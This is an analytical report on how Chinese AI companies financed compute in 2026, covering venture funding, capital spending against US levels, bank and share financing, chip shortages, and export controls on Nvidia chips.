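
In *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), the data company PitchBook counted $9.1 billion of venture deals in Chinese AI in 2026 through April 12. That was nearly as much as the $10.5 billion it counted in all of 2025. At that pace, the full-year total would be about $33 billion, well above the record of $23.3 billion from 2021.

The increase came from bigger deals. PitchBook counted 286 deals in those 102 days, almost exactly the 2025 rate. Four of them accounted for $4.05 billion, or 45% of the money. At the 2025 pace, funding would have reached about $2.9 billion by April 12, so these four deals explain roughly two-thirds of the rise. The largest, at $2 billion, went to Rokid, which makes augmented-reality gadgets, and $787 million went to Earendil Labs, which sells AI tools for biotechnology. Only the other two, Moonshot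 and StepFun, develop models, and together they raised less than $1.3 billion.

According to OODA Loop, Zero2IPO, the research firm that also counted the guidance funds, gave a much higher figure of more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter alone, up 185% from a year earlier. Zero2IPO covers private equity as well as venture capital, and it found nearly 600 AI deals, about twice as many as PitchBook found in a slightly longer period.

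Zero2IPO also seems to define AI more broadly. *一季度AI领域总投资金额超1100亿元 产业链投资机会加速涌现* (Dou, 2026), which describes the count, mentions robots, cloud computing and self-driving cars. It also mentions the cornerstone investments in the Hong Kong listings, which PitchBook would not treat as venture deals. Those investments can't explain much of the gap, because cornerstone investors put only about 5 billion yuan into Zhipu and MiniMax.

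The gap between the two AI totals probably comes more from Zero2IPO's broader coverage of deals than from the definition of AI. Zero2IPO counted 234.4 billion yuan ($34.5 billion) of investment in all industries, and AI received 47% of it. In PitchBook's data the AI share was 38%, which implies a total of only about $24 billion for all industries. Applying that 38% to Zero2IPO's total would still give about $13 billion for AI. PitchBook may also lack amounts for many deals. Its average of $199 million per deal in 2026 matches its AI total only if it had amounts for about 46 of the 286 deals. Its list of large deals includes a $700 million round for DeepSeek in August 2025, although other accounts describe DeepSeek's 2026 round as its first.

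Some of the money had moved from other industries. According to Zero2IPO, AI investment rose by about 70 billion yuan from the first quarter of 2025, while total investment rose by only about 30 billion, so investment in everything else fell by about a quarter.

Fundraising sped up in the spring. Chinese AI startups raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44 billion) in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai's *上半年3000亿元涌入中国AI创业公司 创投资金加速涌向AI和硬科技* (2026). Companies that put AI into robots and other machines raised nearly $14 billion in the same six months, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026), so perhaps a third of the total went to them.

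Zero2IPO's chairman, Ni Zhengdong, joked at a conference in June that investors who met a company three days late would find its funding round already closed. 上海证券报's *“AI+科技”带动一级市场回暖* (2026) also reports his estimate that 90% of private-market money was going into "AI plus technology". That category includes chips, quantum computing, nuclear fusion and commercial spaceflight, so the estimate does not measure AI funding.

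Not everyone benefited from the boom. In May, Caixin reported that fund managers were still trying to raise about 2.5 times as much as investors were willing to give them. The ten largest managers had taken about 80% of the money raised in 2025.

### The comparison with US funding

OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in the first quarter of 2026, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026). That is more than 13 times PitchBook's funding total for the whole Chinese AI industry and more than seven times Zero2IPO's.

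Yap puts venture capital investment across all industries that quarter at $20 billion in China and $267 billion in the United States. He runs the Asian business of a financing company and argues that AI startups need new ways to borrow, so he has an interest in describing money as scarce. But the gap is too large for that to matter much. Even without OpenAI's round, US companies would have raised about seven times as much as Chinese ones.

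The leading Chinese developers caught up a little during the year. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan, including share sales, according to a summary of Rhodium Group's research in TOP创新区研究院's *荣鼎报告审视中国AI融资* (2026). That is about 20 times as much, but the total of about $27 billion is still less than the $30.6 billion Anthropic raised in one round in the first quarter.

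Private funding is a flawed measure of the gap, however. Lee cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Such figures hardly include Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, because their parent companies fund them. Google also funds its own models, but independent companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic account for more of the leading US models. Capital spending is a fairer comparison because it includes the data centers that large companies build.

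### Rhodium Group's forecast

For its September study, Rhodium Group examined the finances of 13 companies of four kinds:

- Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei and the state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom
- the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax
- GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei, which run data centers for other companies

Rhodium describes all 13 as listed companies, although Huawei is privately owned. ByteDance is not one of the 13, but the spending forecast evidently includes it, because Rhodium names ByteDance's enlarged plan as the biggest reason for the growth in 2026.

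Rhodium based its forecast on plans announced by the large cloud and telecoms companies. It expects Chinese AI capital spending to rise by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and by another 39% in 2027. US companies will spend about $800 billion on data centers in 2026, nearly six times as much as the Chinese total for that year.

Other forecasters reach similar ratios. Lee cites estimates by Goldman Sachs and the investment firm Capital Group, and Caixin (2026) reports estimates by the credit-rating agency Moody's.

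| Forecast of 2026 spending | China | United States | US spending as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, late 2025 | Over $70 billion | – | 5 to 7 |
| Capital Group | $118 billion | $791 billion | 6.7 |
| Moody's, September 2026 | $140–165 billion | Over $785 billion | About 6 |
| Rhodium Group, September 2026 | $139 billion | About $800 billion | 5.8 |

Estimates for China roughly doubled between late 2025 and September 2026, although the forecasts cover different companies. Expectations for the United States rose about as fast, so the ratio between the two hardly changed.

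It is less clear how much the gap narrowed from the year before. BOFIT (2026), an institute at the Bank of Finland, cites a Rhodium estimate that US companies invested about ten times as much in data centers as Chinese ones in 2025, which would mean the gap narrowed substantially. Capital Group puts the 2025 ratio at 7.5, which would mean it narrowed less.

Prices also differ between the two countries. Industrial electricity costs 30% to 60% less in China than in developed markets, but Nvidia's best chips cost far more there than elsewhere. Chips are the larger expense, so the two countries probably differ more in what their money buys than in how much they spend.

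### Where the cash went

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Alibaba had the largest shortfall. From April to June, its operations brought in 23 billion yuan in cash, while it spent 67.7 billion on capital projects.

The total looks worse than it was because Tencent paid about 51 billion yuan in advance for AI computing in the same quarter. Without those prepayments, the three companies would have had free cash flow of about 35 billion yuan in the half year, still well below the 85 billion they averaged per half year in 2025. The prepayments were also real spending, even if they came early. Tencent may have made them to secure its supply, in which case the chip shortage contributed to the fall in cash flow.

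The older businesses that fund AI were also weakening. In 2025, 57% of the large cloud companies' revenue depended on consumer spending in China, through shopping, entertainment and advertising. Alibaba's adjusted e-commerce profit fell 44% in the year to March 2026, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan.

AI itself brought in little by comparison. Rhodium put the ARR of all Chinese AI models at $10.7 billion, less than 8% of the year's planned capital spending and about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned. ByteDance's Doubao had more than 200 million daily users but took in less than 1 million yuan a day from them, mostly in shopping commissions. Douyin, ByteDance's video app, was earning an estimated 1 billion yuan a day from advertising.

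The 8% figure leaves out some of what AI earns. Tencent's advertising revenue rose by 22% in the second quarter, to 43.6 billion yuan, and the company credited much of the increase to AI that chooses and prices ads better. Cloud companies also earn money by renting out compute. But Alibaba's cloud business kept only about 10% of its revenue as adjusted operating profit in the first half of 2026, while Amazon's and Google's kept 39% and 34%. Even rapid growth in Chinese cloud revenue therefore pays for relatively few new data centers.

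US companies had cash-flow problems too. The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They could keep spending because investors were willing to lend them very large sums.

### Shares and bank loans instead of bonds

The five US companies raised a net $163 billion from debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Most of the $163 billion came from long-term bonds, which are loans divided into small pieces and sold to many investors, who can trade them. Chinese companies have made little use of bonds to pay for AI.

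Rhodium says Chinese companies choose bank loans over bonds because loans require them to disclose less about their finances, and because Chinese banks like data centers as collateral, the property a lender can seize if a borrower doesn't pay. Interest rates don't explain the choice. In 2025 Tencent and Baidu paid about 2.6% on long-term yuan bonds, while Tencent typically paid 2.8% on long-term yuan bank loans. The US companies paid about 4.4% on their bonds. ByteDance, which has no listed shares to sell, reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China in September 2026.

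Model developers can't borrow nearly that much. They have no profits to pay interest with, and they rent most of their compute, so they own little that a bank could seize. They have to sell shares, either on a stock exchange or to private investors.

China has more than enough savings to pay for AI. Rhodium expects the industry to account for only about 1.5% to 2% of all investment in the country even in 2027. But someone has to be willing to put those savings into companies that may never be profitable, and for the independent developers that means shareholders.

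The private companies depend on the stock market as well. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026, largely because its investors expected to sell their shares after a listing. DeepSeek's hedge-fund money had come from trading Chinese shares. Logan Wright, who wrote the Rhodium study with Endeavour Tian, told CNBC that the leading developers would depend heavily on a strong stock market.

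A long fall in share prices could then also affect companies that don't need to sell shares. If developers can't raise money, they will rent less compute, and the cloud companies will have less reason to build.

So far the connection has been loose. By November the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, had fallen 43% since late July, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). Yet in October, during that decline, DeepSeek closed a funding round twice the size of its first. Investors may still fund the one or two developers they think most likely to win and refuse the rest.

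US companies run a similar risk with bonds. In February investors ordered nearly $5 of bonds for every $1 the large technology companies wanted to sell, but by July they ordered less than $2. Amazon had to pay extra interest that month to sell the longest-term part of a $25 billion issue.

Smaller Chinese data center operators often rely on leasing. In a common arrangement, an operator sells its chips to a leasing company for cash and rents them back. More than half of the new computing centers in the first half of 2026 involved some kind of finance lease. These leases are risky because nobody knows what a used AI chip will be worth in three years. When a company in Sichuan that had financed its chips this way went bankrupt, 15 leasing companies lost money.

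### Alibaba's share sale

On August 23, 2026, three days after reporting its June-quarter results, Alibaba began selling 710 million new shares at HK$112.70 each, its first such sale since listing in Hong Kong. Investors ordered more shares than it had planned to sell, so it increased the sale to HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion). 动察Beating's *大厂AI竞赛从技术周期进入资本周期* (2026) describes it as the largest sale of additional shares by a company listed in Hong Kong. Only Alphabet and Intel had made larger share sales anywhere that year, so US companies were raising money from shares as well as bonds.

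Alibaba promised to spend all the money from its record HK$80 billion share sale on AI, including chips, data centers and model development. The sale raised about 69 billion yuan, roughly what Alibaba had spent on capital projects in the previous three months.

Alibaba held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, before subtracting its debts. At the June quarter's rate of outflow, that would have lasted more than two and a half years. 动察Beating argues that Alibaba wanted money it could keep for a long time. A data center takes years to build and pay for itself, and its contracts can run for 20 years. Bank loans have to be repaid by a fixed date, while shareholders have no right to repayment.

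On November 20 Alibaba's shares were trading at HK$82.30, 27% below what buyers had paid in the sale. At that lower price, the company would have had to issue about 970 million shares instead of 710 million to raise the same HK$80 billion, and existing shareholders would have given up a larger part of the business. A falling share price can make it more expensive even for a rich company to fund data centers by selling shares.

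### Too few chips to spend the money on

A company may spend little on chips because too few are available, even if it has plenty of money. If it budgets 10 billion yuan for chips but can find only 4 billion yuan's worth, it ends the year with 6 billion unspent, and an outsider might conclude that it was cautious or poor. If supply rises to 15 billion yuan's worth the next year, the same budget would no longer cover all the chips it could buy.

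The chip shortage could explain much of the spending gap with the United States. Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50% to 75% of their capital budgets on foreign chips, according to Goldman Sachs. When they can't get those chips, they also need fewer buildings and less cooling equipment.

Tencent's experience in 2025 supports the objection. The company planned to spend a "low teens" percentage of its revenue on capital projects that year, up from less than 5% two years earlier, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. Instead, its capital spending fell after a brief rise at the end of 2024. Rhodium Group attributes this to Tencent's difficulty getting AI chips. Alibaba, which designs its own chips and had better access to data centers abroad, was less affected.

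The large companies had cash to spare. In late 2025 the investment bank UBS calculated that Chinese cloud companies were putting 50% of their operating cash flow into capital spending, compared with 71% for their US counterparts, as reported in Yicai's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check*. The main limit on the largest companies that year was chips rather than money.

That changed in 2026 as SMIC made more chips and Chinese companies found other sources. Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter was 52.8 billion yuan, up 176% from a year earlier, and its payments in the first half exceeded those for all of 2025. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 64.7 billion yuan in the first quarter and about twice that in the second. By then Chinese cloud companies were spending 176% of their cloud revenue on capital projects, compared with 130% in the United States, according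 to figures from the investment bank Jefferies reported in 财联社's *中美云巨头开支大分化* (2026).

Chinese companies evidently had plans ready and spent quickly once they could get chips. Within two quarters they had used up the cash flow that had made them look well funded in 2025. But the large ones could still borrow cheaply or sell shares, and none seems to have turned down chips because it couldn't pay for them. Money was becoming a limit for these companies in 2026, but the shortage of chips probably still limited them more.

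The shortage of money was more serious for independent developers. Stan quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models". High chip prices in China were part of the problem.

Cash flow remained weak in the autumn, and Stan reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had negative cash flows in November. Wright said that month that financing "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. That would require chip supply to keep growing faster than the companies' income. If the new US rules cut off enough chips and foreign data centers, companies could instead have money they can't spend, as Tencent did in 2025.

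## Whether the money could be turned into computing power

Suppose China can get only 1,000 AI servers in a month and developers have 15 billion yuan to spend on them. Each server will sell for about 15 million yuan. If investors give the developers another 4 billion yuan and the supply doesn't change, the price will rise to 19 million and the developers will still have 1,000 servers. If suppliers respond to the new money by finding 250 more servers, the price will stay close to 15 million and the money will have eased the shortage.

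All four explanations depend on which of these cases was closer to the truth in 2026. The market for Nvidia's best chips looked like the first case, since the price of a server with eight B300s in China rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during DeepSeek's second funding round. But companies could also rent computing power from Chinese cloud companies, import Nvidia's H200, use data centers abroad or buy Chinese chips.

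### Renting in China

Computing services took up 72% of Zhipu's research spending in the first half of 2025. If that share held for the rest of the year, Zhipu spent about 2.3 billion yuan on computing for research in 2025, or about 3.2 yuan for every yuan it earned.

If compute took up the same share of MiniMax's research spending in 2025, the company would have spent about $182 million on it, or $2.30 for every dollar of revenue. This excludes the compute used to answer customers' requests.

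Zhipu and MiniMax planned to spend most of the money from their January listings on research, so a large part of it would go to cloud companies. At 2025 rates, the money would have covered about two years of research compute for Zhipu and nearly four for MiniMax. But MiniMax more than doubled its rate of research spending in the first half of 2026, and at that pace its money would cover less than two years.

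MiniMax's July fundraising gave it far more to spend. According to Davis Polk's *MiniMax concurrent HK$16.04 billion placement of shares and convertible bonds*, the company sold 35.6 million new shares and interest-free convertible bonds due in 2027. MiniMax must repay the bonds in cash unless their holders exchange them for shares, which is unlikely if the share price stays far below its July level. The bonds, two-fifths of the money raised, may therefore amount to a short-term loan, which is better suited to renting compute than to buying chips that take years to pay for themselves.

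The table shows how much computing power HK$16.04 billion (about 13.8 billion yuan) could buy at different 2026 prices. For the Ascend 950DT, it uses Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 and that price after Huawei's 60% increase.

| Purchase | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 servers outside China | Over 29,000 | Over 73,000 |
| Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 | 102,000 | 52,000 |
| Ascend 950DTs at $32,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
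| Nvidia B300 servers at the October price in China | 5,800 | 15,000 |

The Ascend rows make Huawei's chips look cheaper to use than they are, because they leave out the cost of servers and the connections between chips. Huawei also could not have filled many orders of this size. DeepSeek alone planned to use 160,000 950DTs, half of what Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. MiniMax's money would have paid for another third of that expected output at $20,000 per chip.

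Companies can avoid the wait for chips by renting them, if the owners are willing. Rhodium Group describes the model developers as major customers of the large cloud companies, which also build competing models. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable in a competition for scarce compute because they would have to rent from their rivals.

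MiniMax was still short of computing power five months after its July fundraising. On December 6 its founder, Yan Junjie, scored the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it, as Chi and Xu report in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The July money alone could have paid for more than three years of research at the company's early 2026 rate of spending. MiniMax may have planned much of M4 before July, but by the end of the year chips limited it more than cash did.

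### Importing the H200

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. That makes it about twice as powerful as an Ascend 950.

Trump's December 2025 decision became policy in January 2026, when the United States began reviewing H200 export applications case by case, subject to security conditions. The chips go from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects its 25% as a tariff, and then to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

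For months, almost no Nvidia H200 chips reached China. In mid-July, Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more companies had US licenses but deliveries were still negligible. By then the Chinese government was as much of an obstacle as the US government, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology.

Beijing let in the first H200 chips that August, deciding on each import separately, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). US licenses reportedly allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them.

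In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. On paper, those chips had about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each. If the report is right, the shortage that autumn was partly the Chinese government's choice.

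But the 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If that covered 600,000 chips, the average price would be $4,000, far below what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, or the figure is too high. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which fits better with several companies receiving 10,000 each.

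On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer sending these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had also left Chinese data center sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

Losing Nvidia completely would leave a large gap. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, estimated that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Rhodium Group had counted on the H200 to support Chinese spending in the second half of 2026, but warned that tension between the US and China could cut off the supply. Its forecast of 932 billion yuan in spending for the year may therefore be too high.

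### Smuggled chips

Some of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China without a license. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. The article does not give the period over which they arrived, so the total cannot be compared directly with Huawei's annual output.

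The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sends its exports. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in China's figures as Taiwanese but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China. The value of Taiwanese servers that China reports importing is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

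Many of those servers could be ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 in value, which is much more typical of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. They call the statistics "infallible", but an average price cannot show what is inside a particular server. SemiAnalysis also sells data on this market.

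Much of the premium that Chinese buyers pay for smuggled B300 servers goes to middlemen for their risk. High prices probably attract more smugglers and bring in some additional chips, but a developer that relies on smuggled chips gets far less compute for its money than a foreign rival.

### Data centers abroad

A Chinese company that could not import a B300 could still use one over the internet, for instance in a data center in Malaysia. Doing so let it avoid the prices charged in China for smuggled chips and get better hardware than it could buy from Huawei. Wang estimates that data centers abroad provided about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms.

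In a forecast made before the United States changed its rules in November, the Institute for Progress expected this compute to grow from about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The increase would have been about twice Huawei's output in 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls, announced the new rule in mid-November. BIS (2026) explained that it wanted to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by using computers in other countries. The rule took effect on November 19, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

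- Suppliers need a US license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.
- Data centers that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- Suppliers also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many US-owned customers.

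The limit for "significant" compute is low, at roughly 760 H100s. The rule scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, and the limit is 12 million. To keep a million H100-equivalents abroad without licenses, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 1,300 data centers. The data centers could not share work over a network, because the rule counts linked data centers as one.

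The rule does not immediately stop Chinese companies from using the chips they already use. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the agency's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged, and the agency is accepting comments until January 19. The agency could also grant licenses. Under the rule, Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from China, according to Nanos and colleagues.

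Suppliers reacted before any of this was settled. On November 26 the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (relayed in The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*, 2026). Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately comment. The report is more credible because Ho had told Kok and colleagues a day earlier that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries in the region.

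The halt is much less certain to last. Nvidia and its partners may only have needed time to work out how to comply. Nvidia also had its own reasons to be careful, since its board had just set up a committee to oversee national security risks and export controls. But the rule already requires licenses for these countries, so shipments may stay low even after the halt ends.

The rule also made some money impossible to use. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would have served ByteDance. Some data center owners with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions could make a future model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he told investors. Alibaba's Eddie Wu said the company might reduce its long-term target for data centers.

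### Training on Chinese chips

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were shifting part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which cites four people familiar with the plans. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) reported that Tencent was considering shifting up to half.

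Chinese chips were already hard to get. Ho said that SMIC's factories were running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. A shortage of HBM also limited Huawei's output, so shifting spending from Nvidia to Huawei would at first mostly lengthen waits or raise prices.

How useful these chips are depends on the task. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and a fault in one can hold up the rest. Running a finished model is easier to divide up, because separate small groups of chips can serve different customers.

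In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. The model showed that Huawei's chips and software could complete a whole training run, but not that they could produce a leading model. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by 2026 standards.

Later examples were bigger. In June the delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese AI chips, according to Chi and Xu. In early December China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model that it reportedly trained on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. China Telecom had broadcast the status of its training system live for three days in November. Engineers from both companies adjusted the model to suit the chips, which raised training speed by 15% to 30%.

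Global Times has an interest in presenting Chinese chips as a success, and it repeated the Xing4.1 figures from other media. Even if all its examples are accurate, they don't show how much longer the work took than it would have on Nvidia chips, or how often it failed. MiniMax's M4 has nearly ten times as many parameters as Xing4.1, and MiniMax did not train it on Chinese chips.

### Running models on Chinese chips

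The evidence is better for running models. On December 1 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek's operating data showed output of 138 tokens a second for a single request, and revenue of about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour per chip at its lower, off-peak prices.

At that rate, a $32,000 chip would bring in its purchase price in about 76 days. The real payback time is longer, because DeepSeek also has to pay for servers, buildings, electricity and staff, and demand is not always high enough to keep every chip busy. Still, the figure helps explain why Huawei could raise its prices and keep a waiting list, since a developer with plenty of customers can make money even on an expensive and relatively weak chip.

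M4, which MiniMax released on December 3, shows how a model's design can save hardware. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reported that it has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion of them, or 2.4%, for each token. Models like this divide most of their parameters into groups and choose a few groups for each token. Producing a token takes roughly two calculations per parameter used, so M4 needs about 130 billion calculations per token instead of the 5.5 trillion it would need if it used every parameter.

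This saves calculation but not storage, because the next token may need a different group, so the chips have to keep all 2.74 trillion parameters in memory. At one byte each, the parameters take up 2,740 gigabytes. A 950DT has about 144 gigabytes of HBM, so MiniMax would need at least 20 of them just to hold the model.

The model also stores data on every token it has already processed, in what engineers call the KV cache. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and M4 can handle up to a million tokens at once. 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) reports that M4's new method of attention, the mechanism that lets the model use earlier text, cuts the cached data for each token to about a quarter of its previous size.

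A chip with 40 gigabytes left for notes can serve ten users at once if each conversation's notes take up 4 gigabytes. If the notes shrink to 1 gigabyte per conversation, the chip can serve 40 users, provided it can calculate fast enough.

MiniMax also moves older notes from HBM to solid-state drives, the storage used in laptops. HBM keeps an index and the notes the model uses most often, and the system fetches the rest while the chip is calculating. The drives are much slower than HBM but far cheaper and easier to get. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨MiniMax推新模型M4 算力約束下充分利用國產晶片* describes the aim as reducing M4's dependence on HBM.

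In MiniMax's tests, one 950DT produced 1,589 tokens a second while giving each user 100 a second, so it served about 16 users at once. MiniMax charges 20 yuan per million output tokens in China. At that price, a fully occupied chip would earn about 114 yuan an hour from output, very close to DeepSeek's figure.

MiniMax also reported that M4 on a 950DT produced three times as many tokens per chip as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 did on Nvidia's GB300. The 950DT has 50% of the GB300's HBM and 13% of its computing power, according to 中国基金报's *逆市拉升，MiniMax一度涨超45%* (2026). But the test compared different models as well as different chips, so it mainly shows that M4 takes less work to run than Kimi. M4 would probably run faster still on a GB300.

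MiniMax adapted M4 to run on Huawei's 950DT and on systems built with Alibaba's M890 chip. Running models more cheaply can also help with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of this work is running the model. MiniMax used 20% as much compute for this stage as for M4's initial training. For later models, Chinese chips could do some of this work, leaving more of the scarce Nvidia chips for initial training.

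### What the share jump suggests

MiniMax's shares rose as much as 48% on December 4, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). They had gained 19% the day before, when social media posts led investors to expect a new model. By late morning on December 4, the gain had shrunk to about 34%. 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* also reported that the early surge had faded.

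Investors had several reasons besides Chinese chips to buy MiniMax's shares. By MiniMax's own results, M4 was the best Chinese open model on 27 of 30 measures, although it trailed the best closed models from abroad. M4 was also cheap, and the share price had fallen so far that good news could raise it sharply. The shares had dropped in October after a disappointing model, so investors cared about quality.

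Zhipu's shares rose about 20% on the same morning in a weak market. A better and cheaper model from a competitor should normally hurt Zhipu. Its rise makes more sense if investors took M4 as evidence that Chinese developers in general could serve customers without Nvidia. The new US rule was only two weeks old, and Caixin noted that the market was worried about a compute shortage. Investors probably do highly value independence from foreign chips, but one day of trading is too little to distinguish this from relief about MiniMax itself.

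They may also have overestimated how independent M4 had made MiniMax. Chinese chips let the company serve more customers, but it still needs other chips to train its next model.

### Which routes widened in 2026

China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, up 146% in a year, according to industry data in Chi and Xu's article. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. If the figure refers to sixteen-bit numbers, as Chinese totals usually do, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. The Institute for Progress expected another million H100-equivalents abroad, which would make the foreign share 28% of the combined total, close to Wang's estimate of 30%.

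The increase over the year was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, considerably more than Huawei was expected to make in 2026. The rest must have come from other Chinese designers and from Nvidia, legally or illegally. The total includes data centers that are idle or badly run, so useful compute probably grew by less. Even so, companies turned a large part of their money into chips, and the example of a fixed 1,000 servers is too pessimistic for the market as a whole.

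Running models on Chinese chips became much more practical during the year, and this source of computing power is the least vulnerable to US government decisions. Its growth depends on how quickly Huawei can get more high-bandwidth memory and how much developers can reduce their need for it. Training on Chinese chips also advanced, from a Zhipu model with 16 billion parameters in January to a China Telecom model with 285 billion in December, but the leading developers had not shown that they could rely on Chinese chips to train their largest models.

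Chinese AI companies had more access to foreign chips in the summer than in December. Legal imports of the H200 began in August and stopped within three months, and data centers abroad lost much of their expected growth in November. Both routes could reopen. A trade truce between China and the United States runs out on January 10, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* (2026), and Beijing still has to decide how to respond to the new restrictions. If the foreign routes stay closed, the large cloud companies will need more of their chips in China for themselves, and Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot may find less compute to rent however much money they raise.
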